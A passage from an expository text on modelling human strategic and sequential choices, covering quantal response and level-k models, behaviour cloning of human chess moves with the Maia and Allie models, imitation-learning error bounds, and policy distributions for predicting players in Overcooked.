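π(a|game) = sum over k of P(k) × π_k(a|game)

where P(k) is the share of players at level k. Jacob's hidden budget for computation has the same form.

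Someone at level 5 in this model believes that everyone else is at level 4, which is odd if most people stop after one or two steps. In the *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player instead responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the average level determines the share of players at each one. With an average of 1.5, 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level 2. A level-2 player then believes that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average of 40 in the guessing game and chooses 27.

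The two models differ most for deep thinkers. A level-10 player in the level-k model guesses below 1. In the cognitive hierarchy model with an average depth of 1.5, even a player of unlimited depth guesses about 22, because she knows that most people don't reason that far.

### When mistakes are cheap

Players may also have accurate beliefs but respond to them imperfectly. An experiment by Goeree and Holt in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* shows that how much this matters depends on how much a mistake costs. Two players each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the player who claimed more also pays a penalty R to the other. If R is above 1, claiming one cent less than the other player is always profitable, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

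With R at 180, about 80% of the 50 participants followed the equilibrium. With R at 5, about the same proportion claimed the maximum of 300. If the other player claims 300, claiming 299 earns 479 cents in the first case and 304 in the second, so a player who also claims 300 gives up 179 cents or only 4. Experience doesn't necessarily move players toward the equilibrium. In a repeated version with claims between 80 and 200 and a penalty of 5, the average claim rose from about 180 to 196 over five rounds, although the equilibrium was 80.

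*Quantal response equilibrium*, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced, makes cheap mistakes more likely than expensive ones. In its most common version, every player follows the Boltzmann rule and correctly anticipates how noisy the others are:

π_i(a) = exp(β × u_i(a, π)) / sum of exp(β × u_i(b, π)) over all options b

Here u_i(a, π) is player i's expected payoff from action a when the others follow their policies in π. The policies appear on both sides of the equation, so a solution is a *fixed point*, a set of policies that stays the same when each player responds to the others. As beta grows, the solutions approach Nash equilibria.

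### Matching pennies with a large prize

Goeree and Holt's version of matching pennies shows how to find such a fixed point. The row player chooses Top or Bottom, and the column player chooses Left or Right. Payoffs are in cents, with the row player's listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

If either player were predictable, the other could exploit it, so in the Nash equilibrium both randomise. A player randomises only if both options have the same expected payoff. The column player's options do when the row player chooses Top with a probability of 50%. The row player's options do when 320q + 40(1 − q) = 40q + 80(1 − q), where q is the probability that the column player chooses Left, so q is 12.5%. Raising the row player's prize from 80 to 320 cents therefore changes the column player's policy but leaves the row player's at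 50%.

For the quantal response equilibrium, let p be the probability of Top. Top is worth 320q − 40 cents more than Bottom, and Left is worth 40 − 80p cents more than Right. With beta at 0.04 per cent of payoff, the two conditions are

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.04 × (320q − 40)))

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.04 × (40 − 80p)))

If p were 80%, the second equation would give a q of 28%, and the first would then give a p of 87%, which is higher than the starting value. Starting from a p of 90% gives 77%, which is lower than the starting value. Both equations hold when the probability of Top is 84% and the probability of Left is 25%.

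Goeree and Holt had 50 students play this game once, along with a symmetric version where the prize for Top and Left was 80 cents and a third version where it was 44 cents.

| Prize for Top and Left | Nash: Top, Left | Quantal response, β = 0.04: Top, Left | Observed: Top, Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 48%, 48% |
| 320 cents | 50%, 12.5% | 84%, 25% | 96%, 16% |
| 44 cents | 50%, 91% | 37%, 60% | 8%, 80% |

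Quantal response correctly predicts that row players will go for the large prize and avoid the small one, but it underestimates how strongly they do so. If both roles have the same beta, the predicted share of row players choosing Top never rises above about 85% with the large prize or falls below about 34% with the small one. The Nash prediction is closer for the column players in both games, though the percentages are imprecise because there were only 25 people in each role.

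A level-k model does better here. A row player who assumes the column player chooses at random expects 180 cents from Top and 60 from Bottom when the prize is large, and 42 from Top and 60 from Bottom when it is small, so she picks Top in the first game and Bottom in the second. A column player who foresees this picks Right in the first and Left in the second, as over three quarters of column players did. Row players at level 3 would foresee that too and switch, but hardly anyone seems to have reasoned that far. People who play a game only once have to form their beliefs by introspection, so it would be surprising if those beliefs were as accurate as quantal response equilibrium requires.

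Quantal response and cognitive hierarchy models can be combined. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer present a model in which players differ in how sharply they respond to payoffs and may underestimate how sharply others respond. The cognitive hierarchy model is then a special case of quantal response with mistaken beliefs.

### Can quantal response fit anything?

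Economists often derive quantal response by adding a random error to each option's expected payoff and assuming the player picks the option with the highest total. The Boltzmann formula follows if the errors are independent draws from one particular distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without such restrictions the theory can fit any behaviour in any single game, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be either independent across options or identically distributed. Requiring both independence and identical distributions does rule out some behaviour.

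Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, explain how a player can usually choose the worse of two options even when the errors average zero. Suppose the options are worth 1 and 2. The player values the better one without error, while the error on the worse one is +2 nine times out of ten and −18 otherwise. The player then chooses the worse option 90% of the time, because it appears to be worth 3. A modeller who can choose the error distribution after seeing the data can produce any percentage this way.

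They reply that nearly all applications assume independent errors with identical distributions, which restricts the model's predictions. With two options, the better one must then have a probability of at least 50%. In the game with the 320-cent prize, Top must therefore have a probability of at least 50% and Left between 12.5% and 50%, which rules out 81% of possible combinations. The observed frequencies, 96% for Top and 16% for Left, fall within these limits. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) obtains similar restrictions without explicit errors, by directly requiring that better options are more likely and that raising an option's payoff makes it more likely.

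The reply answers the theorem, but a modeller can still reintroduce the flexibility in less obvious ways. Separate betas for the two roles, 0.28 for the row player and 0.045 for the column player, fit the observed 96% and 16% exactly. Haile and colleagues mention an earlier study of matching pennies that dropped the common beta because it failed to fit. A modeller can also add risk aversion, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found explained data from a variety of such games very well, with similar estimates of risk aversion in each. Risk aversion can't explain the 96%, however, since a risk-averse player values the 320 cents less and should choose Top less often.

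Haile and colleagues recommend working out which outcomes the chosen version of quantal response allows in a given game, and testing it across related games with the same error distribution. They don't conclude that quantal response is wrong. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016) tested it on a series of matching pennies games without assuming a particular error distribution. They rejected quantal response for the pooled data, but could not reject it for over half of the individual players. Pooling players who respond differently could cause the rejection, but a single player also provides less data, which makes a false model harder to reject.

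### Learning play from data

The alternative is to learn the policy directly, with the table of payoffs as the state. Jason Hartford, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown took a step in this direction in 2016 with GameNet, a neural network that learns level-0 behaviour from data instead of assuming random choice. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2025) still describes it as the state of the art for games that people play once and simultaneously, but also shows that its level-0 part is flexible enough to represent strategic reasoning by itself. If so, a large fitted share of level-0 players doesn't mean that many people ignored their opponents. The 2025 paper introduces a network whose level-0 part provably can't represent strategic reasoning.

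The largest dataset comes from Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*. They generated 1,208 games with two options per player, or 2,416 counting each from both players' sides. They recorded 93,460 decisions by 4,673 people, who each played 20 games against changing opponents and learned the results only at the end.

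A neural network that received only the payoffs predicted the choices best. Zhu and colleagues rated the other models by *completeness*, a scale on which random guessing scores 0% and the network scores 100%.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level 2 with noise and beliefs about noise that vary by game | 96% |
| Depth, noise and beliefs about noise that all vary by game | 97% |

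The 82% is striking because the model does not use the opponent's payoffs. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is equally likely to choose either action, so the model mostly predicts that people will choose the row with the higher average payoff. The setting may partly explain the result, since the whole experiment took about ten minutes, which left people at most half a minute per game, and the bonus was no more than 50 cents.

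To find out what the network had learned beyond this, Zhu and colleagues replaced the behavioural model's fixed parameters, one after another, with small neural networks that compute them from the payoffs. Letting the noise vary from game to game closed most of the remaining gap. Suppose one row is worth 10 points more than the other. The model predicts that 95% of people choose the better row in a game where beta is 0.3, but only 62% in a game where beta is 0.05. Letting people's own noise vary mattered more than letting their beliefs about the opponent's noise vary.

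The researchers then looked for features of games that are associated with noisier choices, and combined them into an index of complexity. The features include the number of reasoning steps needed to reach the equilibrium, how hard it is to trade off the two options, the size and spread of the payoffs, and how unequal the payoffs are between the players. In a further experiment with 500 new games and about 1,000 new people, choices again responded less to payoff differences in games with a high index. People also took longer over these games and were less sure of their choices. The index's correlations with these two measures are only 0.23 and 0.24, so it explains about 5% of the variation between games in each.

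These results extend Oprea's point about complexity from gambles to games, and they make it hard to defend using a single beta for all games. However, Zhu and colleagues left out games in which every equilibrium involves randomising, such as matching pennies. The 97% completeness is also relative to one network trained on these data, and that network may have missed some predictable patterns in play.

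### Inferring what several players want

When several people interact, inferring their rewards also requires an assumption about how they respond to each other. Suppose a modeller observes the 96% and 16% choice frequencies in the game with the 320-cent prize and knows every payoff except what the column player gets for Bottom and Left, which is really 80 cents. Under Nash equilibrium, the column player must be indifferent between Left and Right. Since the row player chooses Bottom only 4% of the time, the unknown payoff would have to be $10.

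Quantal response avoids this error, but it also shows that the data barely constrain the estimate, which is 79 cents with beta at 0.045 and −36 cents with beta at 0.04. A payoff that matters in one game out of 25 has little influence on behaviour, so a small change in the assumed noise can outweigh it. Assuming Nash equilibrium gives a precise estimate that doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

Bergerson (2021), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reviews methods for this problem and concludes that Nash equilibrium is poorly suited to human behaviour. More general equilibrium concepts, including one based on noisy best responses, did better, as did some methods that model recursive reasoning. One of these methods infers both each person's depth of reasoning and their reward. It was tested on simulated games and on recordings of drivers in a forced merge. The method assumes that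 each driver's depth stays constant, but in the recordings depth seemed to fluctuate at the start of a merge, while the drivers were still competing over who would go first.

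## Learning the policy directly from recorded choices

In Zhu and colleagues' games, the network that best predicted people's choices was trained only on recorded choices, without any theory of how people reason. Modellers can use this method, called behaviour cloning, for any kind of decision that has been recorded.

### How behaviour cloning works

The modeller first chooses what information the state includes, because the policy can respond only to that information. She then collects pairs of states and actions and fits a function that gives the probability of each available action in a given state. A computer adjusts the function step by step to lower its log loss on these pairs. The loss falls when the function gives the recorded actions higher probabilities.

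The state can also include traits of the person, such as age or skill. A single function can then learn a different policy for each group while sharing what the groups have in common.

Suppose a chess player's knight is under attack. Of the players who reach this position, 60% move the knight, 30% defend it and 10% overlook the threat and push a pawn. A model that predicts exactly these percentages has an average log loss of 0.90. A model that gives 98% to moving the knight and 1% to each of the other two has a log loss of 1.85, because it gave very low probabilities to what 40% of the players did. Minimising log loss therefore moves a model's predictions towards the true frequencies.

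Both models give the same action the highest probability, so both match 60% of the players' moves, and no model can match more without further information about the player. If a modeller kept only the most likely action, her simulated players would always save the knight, although one real player in ten doesn't.

### Predicting human chess moves

Chess suits this method because websites record every position and move, and each player has a rating that measures skill. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of the time. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine neural networks called Maia, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million games played on the website Lichess. The networks were based on the design of AlphaZero, which learned to win by playing against itself,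 but they learned to predict the next human move. The researchers excluded opening moves from the tests, because many players memorise them, along with moves made with under 30 seconds left on the clock.

The Maia networks matched 46–52.9% of human moves, depending on the network and the players' rating. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, matched 33–41%, and Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. Each Maia network did best on players rated close to those it had learned from, while no version of Stockfish or Leela was specific to a skill level in this way.

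The Stockfish result is also evidence against limited foresight as a model of human error. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions, which looked between 1 and 15 moves ahead. The deepest versions were the best predictors at almost every rating, although they play far better than the people they were predicting. If weak players were like strong players who look less far ahead, the shallow versions should have predicted them best. This doesn't rule out limited foresight in general, because Stockfish also judges positions differently from a person. But it shows that an optimal player weakened to a human's win rate doesn't necessarily lose in the way a human does.

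### Conditioning on skill

Nine separate networks can give erratic predictions. They might predict that players rated 1400 find the right move, players rated 1500 miss it, and players rated 1600 find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that also takes both players' ratings as input. It sorts ratings into 11 bands and learns an *embedding* for each, a list of numbers that affects how the network processes the board. The probability it assigned to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of a random sample of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks.

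Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, avoided bands altogether. Their model, Allie, learns only two embeddings, one for a rating of 500 and one for 3000, and mixes them for every rating k in between:

e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), with γ = (3000 − k)/2500

A player rated 1500 gets 60% of the weak embedding and 40% of the strong one. Someone rated 1503 gets nearly the same mixture, so the model doesn't need many games at each exact rating. Tang and colleagues chose bands because behaviour doesn't change linearly with rating. Mixing also allows nonlinear changes, because the network that processes the mixture is nonlinear.

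Maia-3, the latest Maia model, also mixes two embeddings. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares it with its predecessors on the 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had set aside for testing.

| Model | Parameters | Uses earlier moves | Uses search | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | No | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | No | 55.7% |
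| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small version | 5 million | Yes | No | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, large version | 79 million | Yes | No | 57.1% |

The comparison may be a little unfair to Maia-2, because Tang and colleagues developed it on rapid games and the test positions come from faster blitz games. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, matched 53.7% when given the moves so far as text.

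Accuracy has risen slowly since 2020, when the original Maia networks would have scored 51.6% on the same positions. Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy has a ceiling at low and intermediate ratings, which seems to be around 50%. They argue that weaker players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves requires a better understanding of the position. Larger networks helped several times more with strong play than with weak play.

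### Why earlier moves help

In chess, the best move depends on the board and a few details such as whose turn it is and whether castling is still allowed, but not on how the pieces got there. Tang and colleagues therefore gave Maia-2 only the current position, and described the effect of history on human choices as "anecdotally small".

Later measurements contradict this. A version of Maia-3 with 5 million parameters matched 54.0% of moves from the current position alone and 55.4% when it also received the previous seven positions. Extending the history to 31 positions added nothing further. In 2020, McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that including earlier positions gave a gain of about three percentage points.

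Earlier moves can show what a player is trying to do. Someone who has spent three moves bringing pieces towards the enemy king will probably continue the attack even if a quiet move elsewhere is better. Earlier moves can also show how well the player is playing today, whereas a rating averages over many games. In Monroe and colleagues' tests, including earlier moves improved predictions most at low ratings, where accuracy had seemed closest to its ceiling. Some of the apparent randomness in weak players' moves therefore came from information the model lacked, and other inputs might reduce it further.

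### Adding search

A player considering a tempting capture may see that it loses a rook two moves later. A network trained by behaviour cloning can learn that players rarely make such captures, but it doesn't calculate the sequence for each new position. Chess engines do this by *search*, trying out moves and replies and evaluating the resulting positions.

Search helps predict a person's move when that person would have found what the search finds. If a beginner plays a capture without noticing that it loses a rook, search can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. For a grandmaster, search is more likely to correct a mistaken prediction. The evidence mostly fits this pattern. Even a small amount of search lowered the accuracy of the original Maia networks by 5 to 10 points. Allie searches for longer in positions where it predicts that a human would think for longer, and this improved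 its accuracy only for players rated about 2300 or above.

How the modeller uses the search also matters. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players. When they had the model play whichever move the search examined most, the share of matched moves fell from 45.5% to 26.3%, even though these were some of the strongest players of the twentieth century. The search brought the model's overall distribution of moves closer to each player's own, but they caution that their measure of this closeness may partly reflect smoothing.

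*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) uses search as an input to a learned model. A small network receives Maia-3's 16 most likely moves and Stockfish's evaluation of each, and learns from data how much to adjust the moves' probabilities. This lowered log loss by less than 1% for players rated between 2500 and 2800, about 4% between 2800 and 2900, and 22% above 3000. In blitz games by players above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Carlson attributes the gain above 2800 to the evaluations, because versions trained on the same data without them didn't show it. These results come from a single-author preprint, and the group above 3000 contains only 105 players.

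Carlson also removed accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. These accounts had supplied 76–98% of the data at ratings above 3000. A model fitted to the unfiltered data would have learned largely how engines play, and Stockfish's evaluations would have seemed to predict "human" moves very well.

### Modelling individual players

Players with the same rating may have different habits. The obvious way to model one player is to continue training a general model on that player's games, but this takes a lot of data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work of this kind needed about 5,000 games per player to improve on the original Maia, which take roughly 1,000 hours to play. With 1,000 games, the personal model was worse than the general one. Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games.

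Maia4All works with 20 games from a new player. It starts from Maia-2 and trains it further on a set of frequent players from all rating bands, each with their own embedding. Another network then finds the players in this set who are most similar to the new one and averages their embeddings. Finally, Maia4All adjusts this average to fit the new player's games and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

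With 20 games from each of 110 previously unseen players, Maia4All matched 53.2% of their moves, compared with about 51.5% for Maia-2. Adjusting Maia-2's embeddings directly, without the intermediate step, gave 51.9%. Maia4All's accuracy rose only to 53.7% with 500 games per player. Adjusting the whole model was slightly worse than adjusting only the embedding with 20 games, and slightly better with 500.

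Personal style makes a small difference to the next move but is easy to recognise over many moves. From 20 games, the matching network picked the right player out of 1,100 familiar ones 89% of the time. A slight preference that changes one move in fifty hardly affects how accurately the next move can be predicted, but 20 games contain about 800 positions where such preferences can show.

The gains for very strong players have been smaller. Personal embeddings raised accuracy by half a point for the 16 players studied by Sogliuzzo and colleagues and by 0.2 points for Carlson's highest group. Chess models can also use many thousands of other people's games for comparison, but a method that has to learn from minutes of one person's behaviour in an unfamiliar task can't.

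### The same error from a different cause

When Maia-2 imitates a beginner, it often leaves pieces where the opponent can take them. A beginner may do this because she hasn't noticed the attack. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether the model makes the error for a similar reason, using positions where it blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones.

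They first trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact about the position from the network's internal numbers. The probes covered 172 facts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. Their average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating setting. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others. The network therefore still encodes that a piece is under threat when it imitates a beginner who ignores the threat.

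A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the information was enough for better moves, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the output layer, which converts the network's internal numbers into move probabilities. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the new layer only on internal numbers from the highest rating setting, so most of the improvement didn't depend on training it on numbers from low rating settings.

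The 82.8% overstates how much unused chess skill Maia-2 has at the low-rated setting. Maia-2 could already find the best move in every test position at a high setting. Jiao and colleagues also trained a separate output layer for each type of threat or tactic, so each layer was tuned in advance to the concept it was tested on. On positions involving other concepts, these layers mostly did worse than the original. The experiment also doesn't show that Maia-2's weak play normally arises in its output layer, since ratings enter the network earlier. The 172 facts don't include plans several moves deep.

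Even so, the results show that a policy can reproduce a beginner's errors without reproducing their cause. This doesn't matter for predicting more games by similar beginners, but it does if a coach wants to use the model to choose a lesson. A player who doesn't notice threats might benefit from exercises in spotting them, while one who notices them but misjudges their importance needs something else. Both could make the same moves before the lesson, so the coach can't use a policy fitted to those moves to tell which lesson will work.

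### How theory reduces the data needed

Most kinds of decision leave fewer records than chess. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices in thousands of gamble problems, far more than earlier experiments had used. They then trained neural networks on these choices, building a different amount of existing theory into each network.

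As a simplified illustration of the theory, suppose every gamble offers one of ten prizes with one of ten probabilities, and otherwise pays nothing. There are then 100 possible gambles and 4,950 pairs of different gambles.

| What the model assumes | Quantities to learn |
|---|---|
| Each prize has a utility, and people multiply it by the true probability | 10 utilities |
| Each prize has a utility and each probability has a weight | 10 utilities and 10 weights |
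| Each gamble has a value that doesn't depend on the alternative | 100 values |
| Nothing beyond a probability of choosing each option | 4,950 probabilities |

The first row corresponds to expected utility and the second to a simple form of prospect theory. A theory reduces the data needed because it lets the modeller use one choice to predict many others. If someone prefers a 50% chance of $20 to a 40% chance of $30, a model in the second row learns about every problem with a $20 prize, while a model in the last row learns only about this pair, unless the network happens to give similar predictions for similar pairs.

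Peterson and colleagues let neural networks learn the shapes of the utility and weighting functions instead of fixing them with a formula. With little data, networks constrained by theory predicted choices best. As the data grew, less constrained networks overtook them, and with all the data the best predictions came from a network that could combine information about both gambles in any way. So how people value a gamble depends partly on the alternative, which neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory allows.

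The researchers used this result to build a more interpretable model, which mixes different utility and weighting functions according to the problem. Its accuracy came close to that of the unconstrained network. A modeller with only a few hundred choices should therefore probably start with a theory and relax it where it fails on held-out data.

A large dataset can still be unrepresentative. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas and colleagues (2024) found that the online participants chose closer to 50:50 than people in laboratory studies, even when one gamble was clearly better. They attribute this to extra noise in the online choices. A network trained on those choices learns the noise as part of the policy.

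### Errors that compound

All the accuracy figures so far measure how well a policy predicts single actions in situations that people had reached themselves. In a rollout, an early mistake by the fitted policy can lead to states that are rare or absent in the record. For example, a car that imitates a careful driver may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The driver was almost never there, so the policy has few examples of how to steer back, and it may drift further.

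Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a task has T steps, each step can cost between 0 and 1, and the fitted policy departs from the demonstrator's choice with probability ε in the states the demonstrator visits. In the worst case, one mistake spoils every later step. The extra cost is then at most

T²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10. The fitted policy has only about a 9.5% chance of making any mistake during the task, but it can lose nearly 100 steps if the mistake comes early. A policy that never recovers from a mistake loses an average of 4.9 steps per run, which is within the bound.

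DAgger, which Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, gets the missing examples by asking the demonstrator. The learner acts with its current policy and records the states it reaches. The demonstrator says what she would have done in each, and the learner adds her answers to the data, retrains and repeats. The corresponding bound is

uTε

where ε is now the error rate in states the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that a single mistake can cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards. If u is 1, the bound for the same numbers is 0.1. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, u is 100 and the bound is 10 again. Asking the demonstrator helps a car that drifts towards the edge, but not one that has already gone over a cliff.

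DAgger is often impractical for modelling people. The players in an old database can't say what they would have done in new positions, and a driver's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what she does at the wheel.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) revised the case against plain cloning in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* The bound of T²ε treats the error rate per step as given. They asked how the error depends on the number of recorded episodes when the modeller minimises log loss. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, her policy is among the candidates the modeller considers, and one rule applies at every step. The chance that the fitted policy departs from hers anywhere in an episode then depends on the number of episodes and candidate policies, but not on the length of the episode. The extra cost is of the order

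R × ln(number of candidate policies) / number of episodes

where R is the largest possible total cost. With 10,000 candidates, 1,000 episodes and a total cost of up to 100, this is about 0.9.

Both bounds are correct. Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, doubling the length of the episodes roughly halves the error rate per step, so T²ε grows in proportion to T rather than T². They also show that, without further assumptions about the candidate policies, questioning the demonstrator can't improve on this guarantee. For demonstrators who choose at random, the error may shrink more slowly as episodes are added. If the state leaves out something that affects the demonstrator's choices, the modeller may have no correct policy to find.

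People often violate these assumptions, so the modeller still needs to run rollouts. Kim and colleagues' cloned pedestrians, for example, predicted single actions best but got across the road too rarely. Allie shows a similar gap. It matched 55.9% of human moves with search and 55.7% without it, but in complete games against opponents rated around 2500, it played at a level of 2528 with search and only 2136 without it. Drift into unfamiliar positions may not explain this gap, since one blunder is enough to lose a game against a strong player. Allie does become less reliable in unfamiliar positions, however. In real games its most likely move was practically always legal, even when its king was in check, but in games made up of random moves, 3.4% of its most likely moves in check were illegal.

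### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A cloned policy can also fail because it relies on the wrong part of the state. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that learns from video of the road and the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light. When the policy drives, the light stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy doesn't brake because the light is off. If the video hadn't shown the dashboard, the policy would have had to learn to brake from seeing a pedestrian in front of the car, so the extra information made it worse.

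More recordings of the same kind don't help, and held-out data from the same driver don't reveal the problem, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. Including the previous action as an input causes a similar problem when people rarely change their actions. If a driver's action stays the same in 95% of consecutive moments, a policy that always repeats the last action is 95% accurate but never starts to brake. De Haan and colleagues therefore trained policies that rely on different parts of the state, and chose among them by letting them act or by asking the demonstrator about selected states.

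Modelling the commuter raises the same difficulty if the state includes yesterday's route. Taking route A yesterday predicts that she will take it today, perhaps because each trip strengthens a habit, or perhaps because she likes the bakery on A. If it is habit, a week of roadworks that forces her onto route B may leave her taking B even after A reopens. If it is the bakery, she will probably go straight back to A, but a policy that relies on yesterday's route will predict that she stays on B.

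## Adapting to one person and acting alongside people

Maia4All needs only 20 games from a new chess player because it can compare her with many others. The modeller predicting the commuter has four mornings of observations and no database of similar drivers, but does know the travel times. The modeller can use these to make a rough first guess, then correct it using the commuter's behaviour.

### A first guess worth two mornings

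The modeller can treat the Boltzmann probabilities for routes A, B and C (25%, 69% and 6% with beta at 0.5) as if they came from two earlier mornings, which count as 0.5 trips on A, 1.4 on B and 0.1 on C. After four real mornings on A, that route has 4.5 of the 6 trips, so its predicted probability rises from 25% to 75%, while B's falls to 23% and C's to 2%. With a fixed reward, the Boltzmann model's probability for A stays at 25%.

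Adding one imaginary trip on each route gave A a similar probability, 71%, but it also made C as likely as B, even though C takes five minutes longer. A first guess based on travel times avoids this.

How much the first guess should count depends on how consistent the modeller expects people to be.

| Weight of the first guess | Chance of A at the start | After one morning on A | After four mornings on A |
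|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 25% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 2 mornings | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 20 mornings | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Unlimited | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In the first row, nearly every driver always takes the same route, but the modeller doesn't know which, so one morning is enough to find out. In the last row, every driver chooses afresh each day with the same probabilities, which is the Boltzmann model. With a weight of two mornings, the probability of four mornings in a row on A is 5.6%, compared with 0.4% under the Boltzmann model.

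This simplified illustration has a single state. If the modeller keeps a separate count for mornings with roadworks, the four ordinary mornings don't affect that count. To learn from so little data in a task with many states, the modeller needs a first guess that links the states.

### A distribution over policies

Laidlaw and Dragan construct such a guess, which they call the *Boltzmann policy distribution*. Boltzmann rationality assigns probabilities to actions or to whole paths. Their version assigns them to policies:

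p(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. Suppose the commuter has only three possible policies, "always A", "always B" and "always C", and J is the return of a single morning. With beta at 0.5, their probabilities are again 25%, 69% and 6%, so the forecast for the first morning is unchanged. But if she takes A that morning, only "always A" is still possible. Unlike in the Boltzmann model, her first choice is evidence about the second, because the same unknown policy produces both.

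The full distribution also includes policies that choose at random, so it adapts more gradually. Before accounting for reward, Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities for each state from a base distribution that strongly favours consistent behaviour. In a game with six actions, their setting gives this initial guess the same weight as 1.2 observations per state.

The reward then links predictions across states. For example, a person might carry apples back and forth past an obstacle. A policy that turns right at one square and back to the left at the next wastes steps, so it has a lower expected return than one that keeps going right. Seeing her turn right once therefore changes the forecast for squares she hasn't reached yet.

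Nobody can list all the policies for a realistic task, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network. It receives the state and a list of random numbers, z, which stays fixed for a whole game and acts as a hidden style. Each z gives a different policy. Training raises the average of

β × J(π) − d(π)

where d(π) is a score from a second network, which learns to tell the first network's policies from random draws from the base distribution. The first term favours competent policies. Without the second, the network could ignore z and always produce the same good policy. In the apple task, with a z of just two numbers, one came to control the direction around the obstacle on the way to the tree and the other the direction on the way back.

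To predict a particular person, the modeller needs to work out which styles fit her actions so far. Laidlaw and Dragan tried estimating z directly, but got better predictions by generating thousands of games with randomly chosen styles and training another network to predict each action from the earlier ones. Neither method needs human data.

### Predicting cooks

For the main test, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, and each soup earns a joint reward of 20. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with the object in front of them. The players can't walk through each other, so they have to coordinate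 their movements as well as the cooking.

Laidlaw and Dragan used the policy distribution to predict, step by step, what people did in recorded games with other people. Neither the Boltzmann model nor a policy that had learned to cook by playing with copies of itself predicted better than random guessing on any of the three kitchen layouts tested. The policy distribution predicted nearly as well as behaviour cloning. The cloned model had learned from other people's games in the same kitchens, while the policy distribution adapted to one person over a single game of under three minutes.

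As with the commuter, some players repeatedly made the same poor move in the same situation. The policy distribution learned to predict that move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting a better one.

The method requires the modeller to know the reward, which is easy in a game that displays the score but not in most of life. It also requires the person to be roughly competent, because it initially assigns a very low probability to policies with a low return. Someone who wanders around the kitchen to look at the decorations would be hard to predict for both reasons.

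### Models of two people who meet

A model of one person may also fail when that person's partner changes. Hanna (2026) tested this in *Amadeus* with eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. The models learned each player's style only from games against people outside the group. Hanna then had the models play each other and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight players.

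One method replaced the embedding for each player's rating with a personal one, which mainly brought the proportions of wins, draws and losses closer to the real ones. A second method adjusted the probabilities of the five most likely moves to suit each player, which mainly improved the match in openings. Assigning each of its learned styles to the player it was learned from matched the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible assignments.

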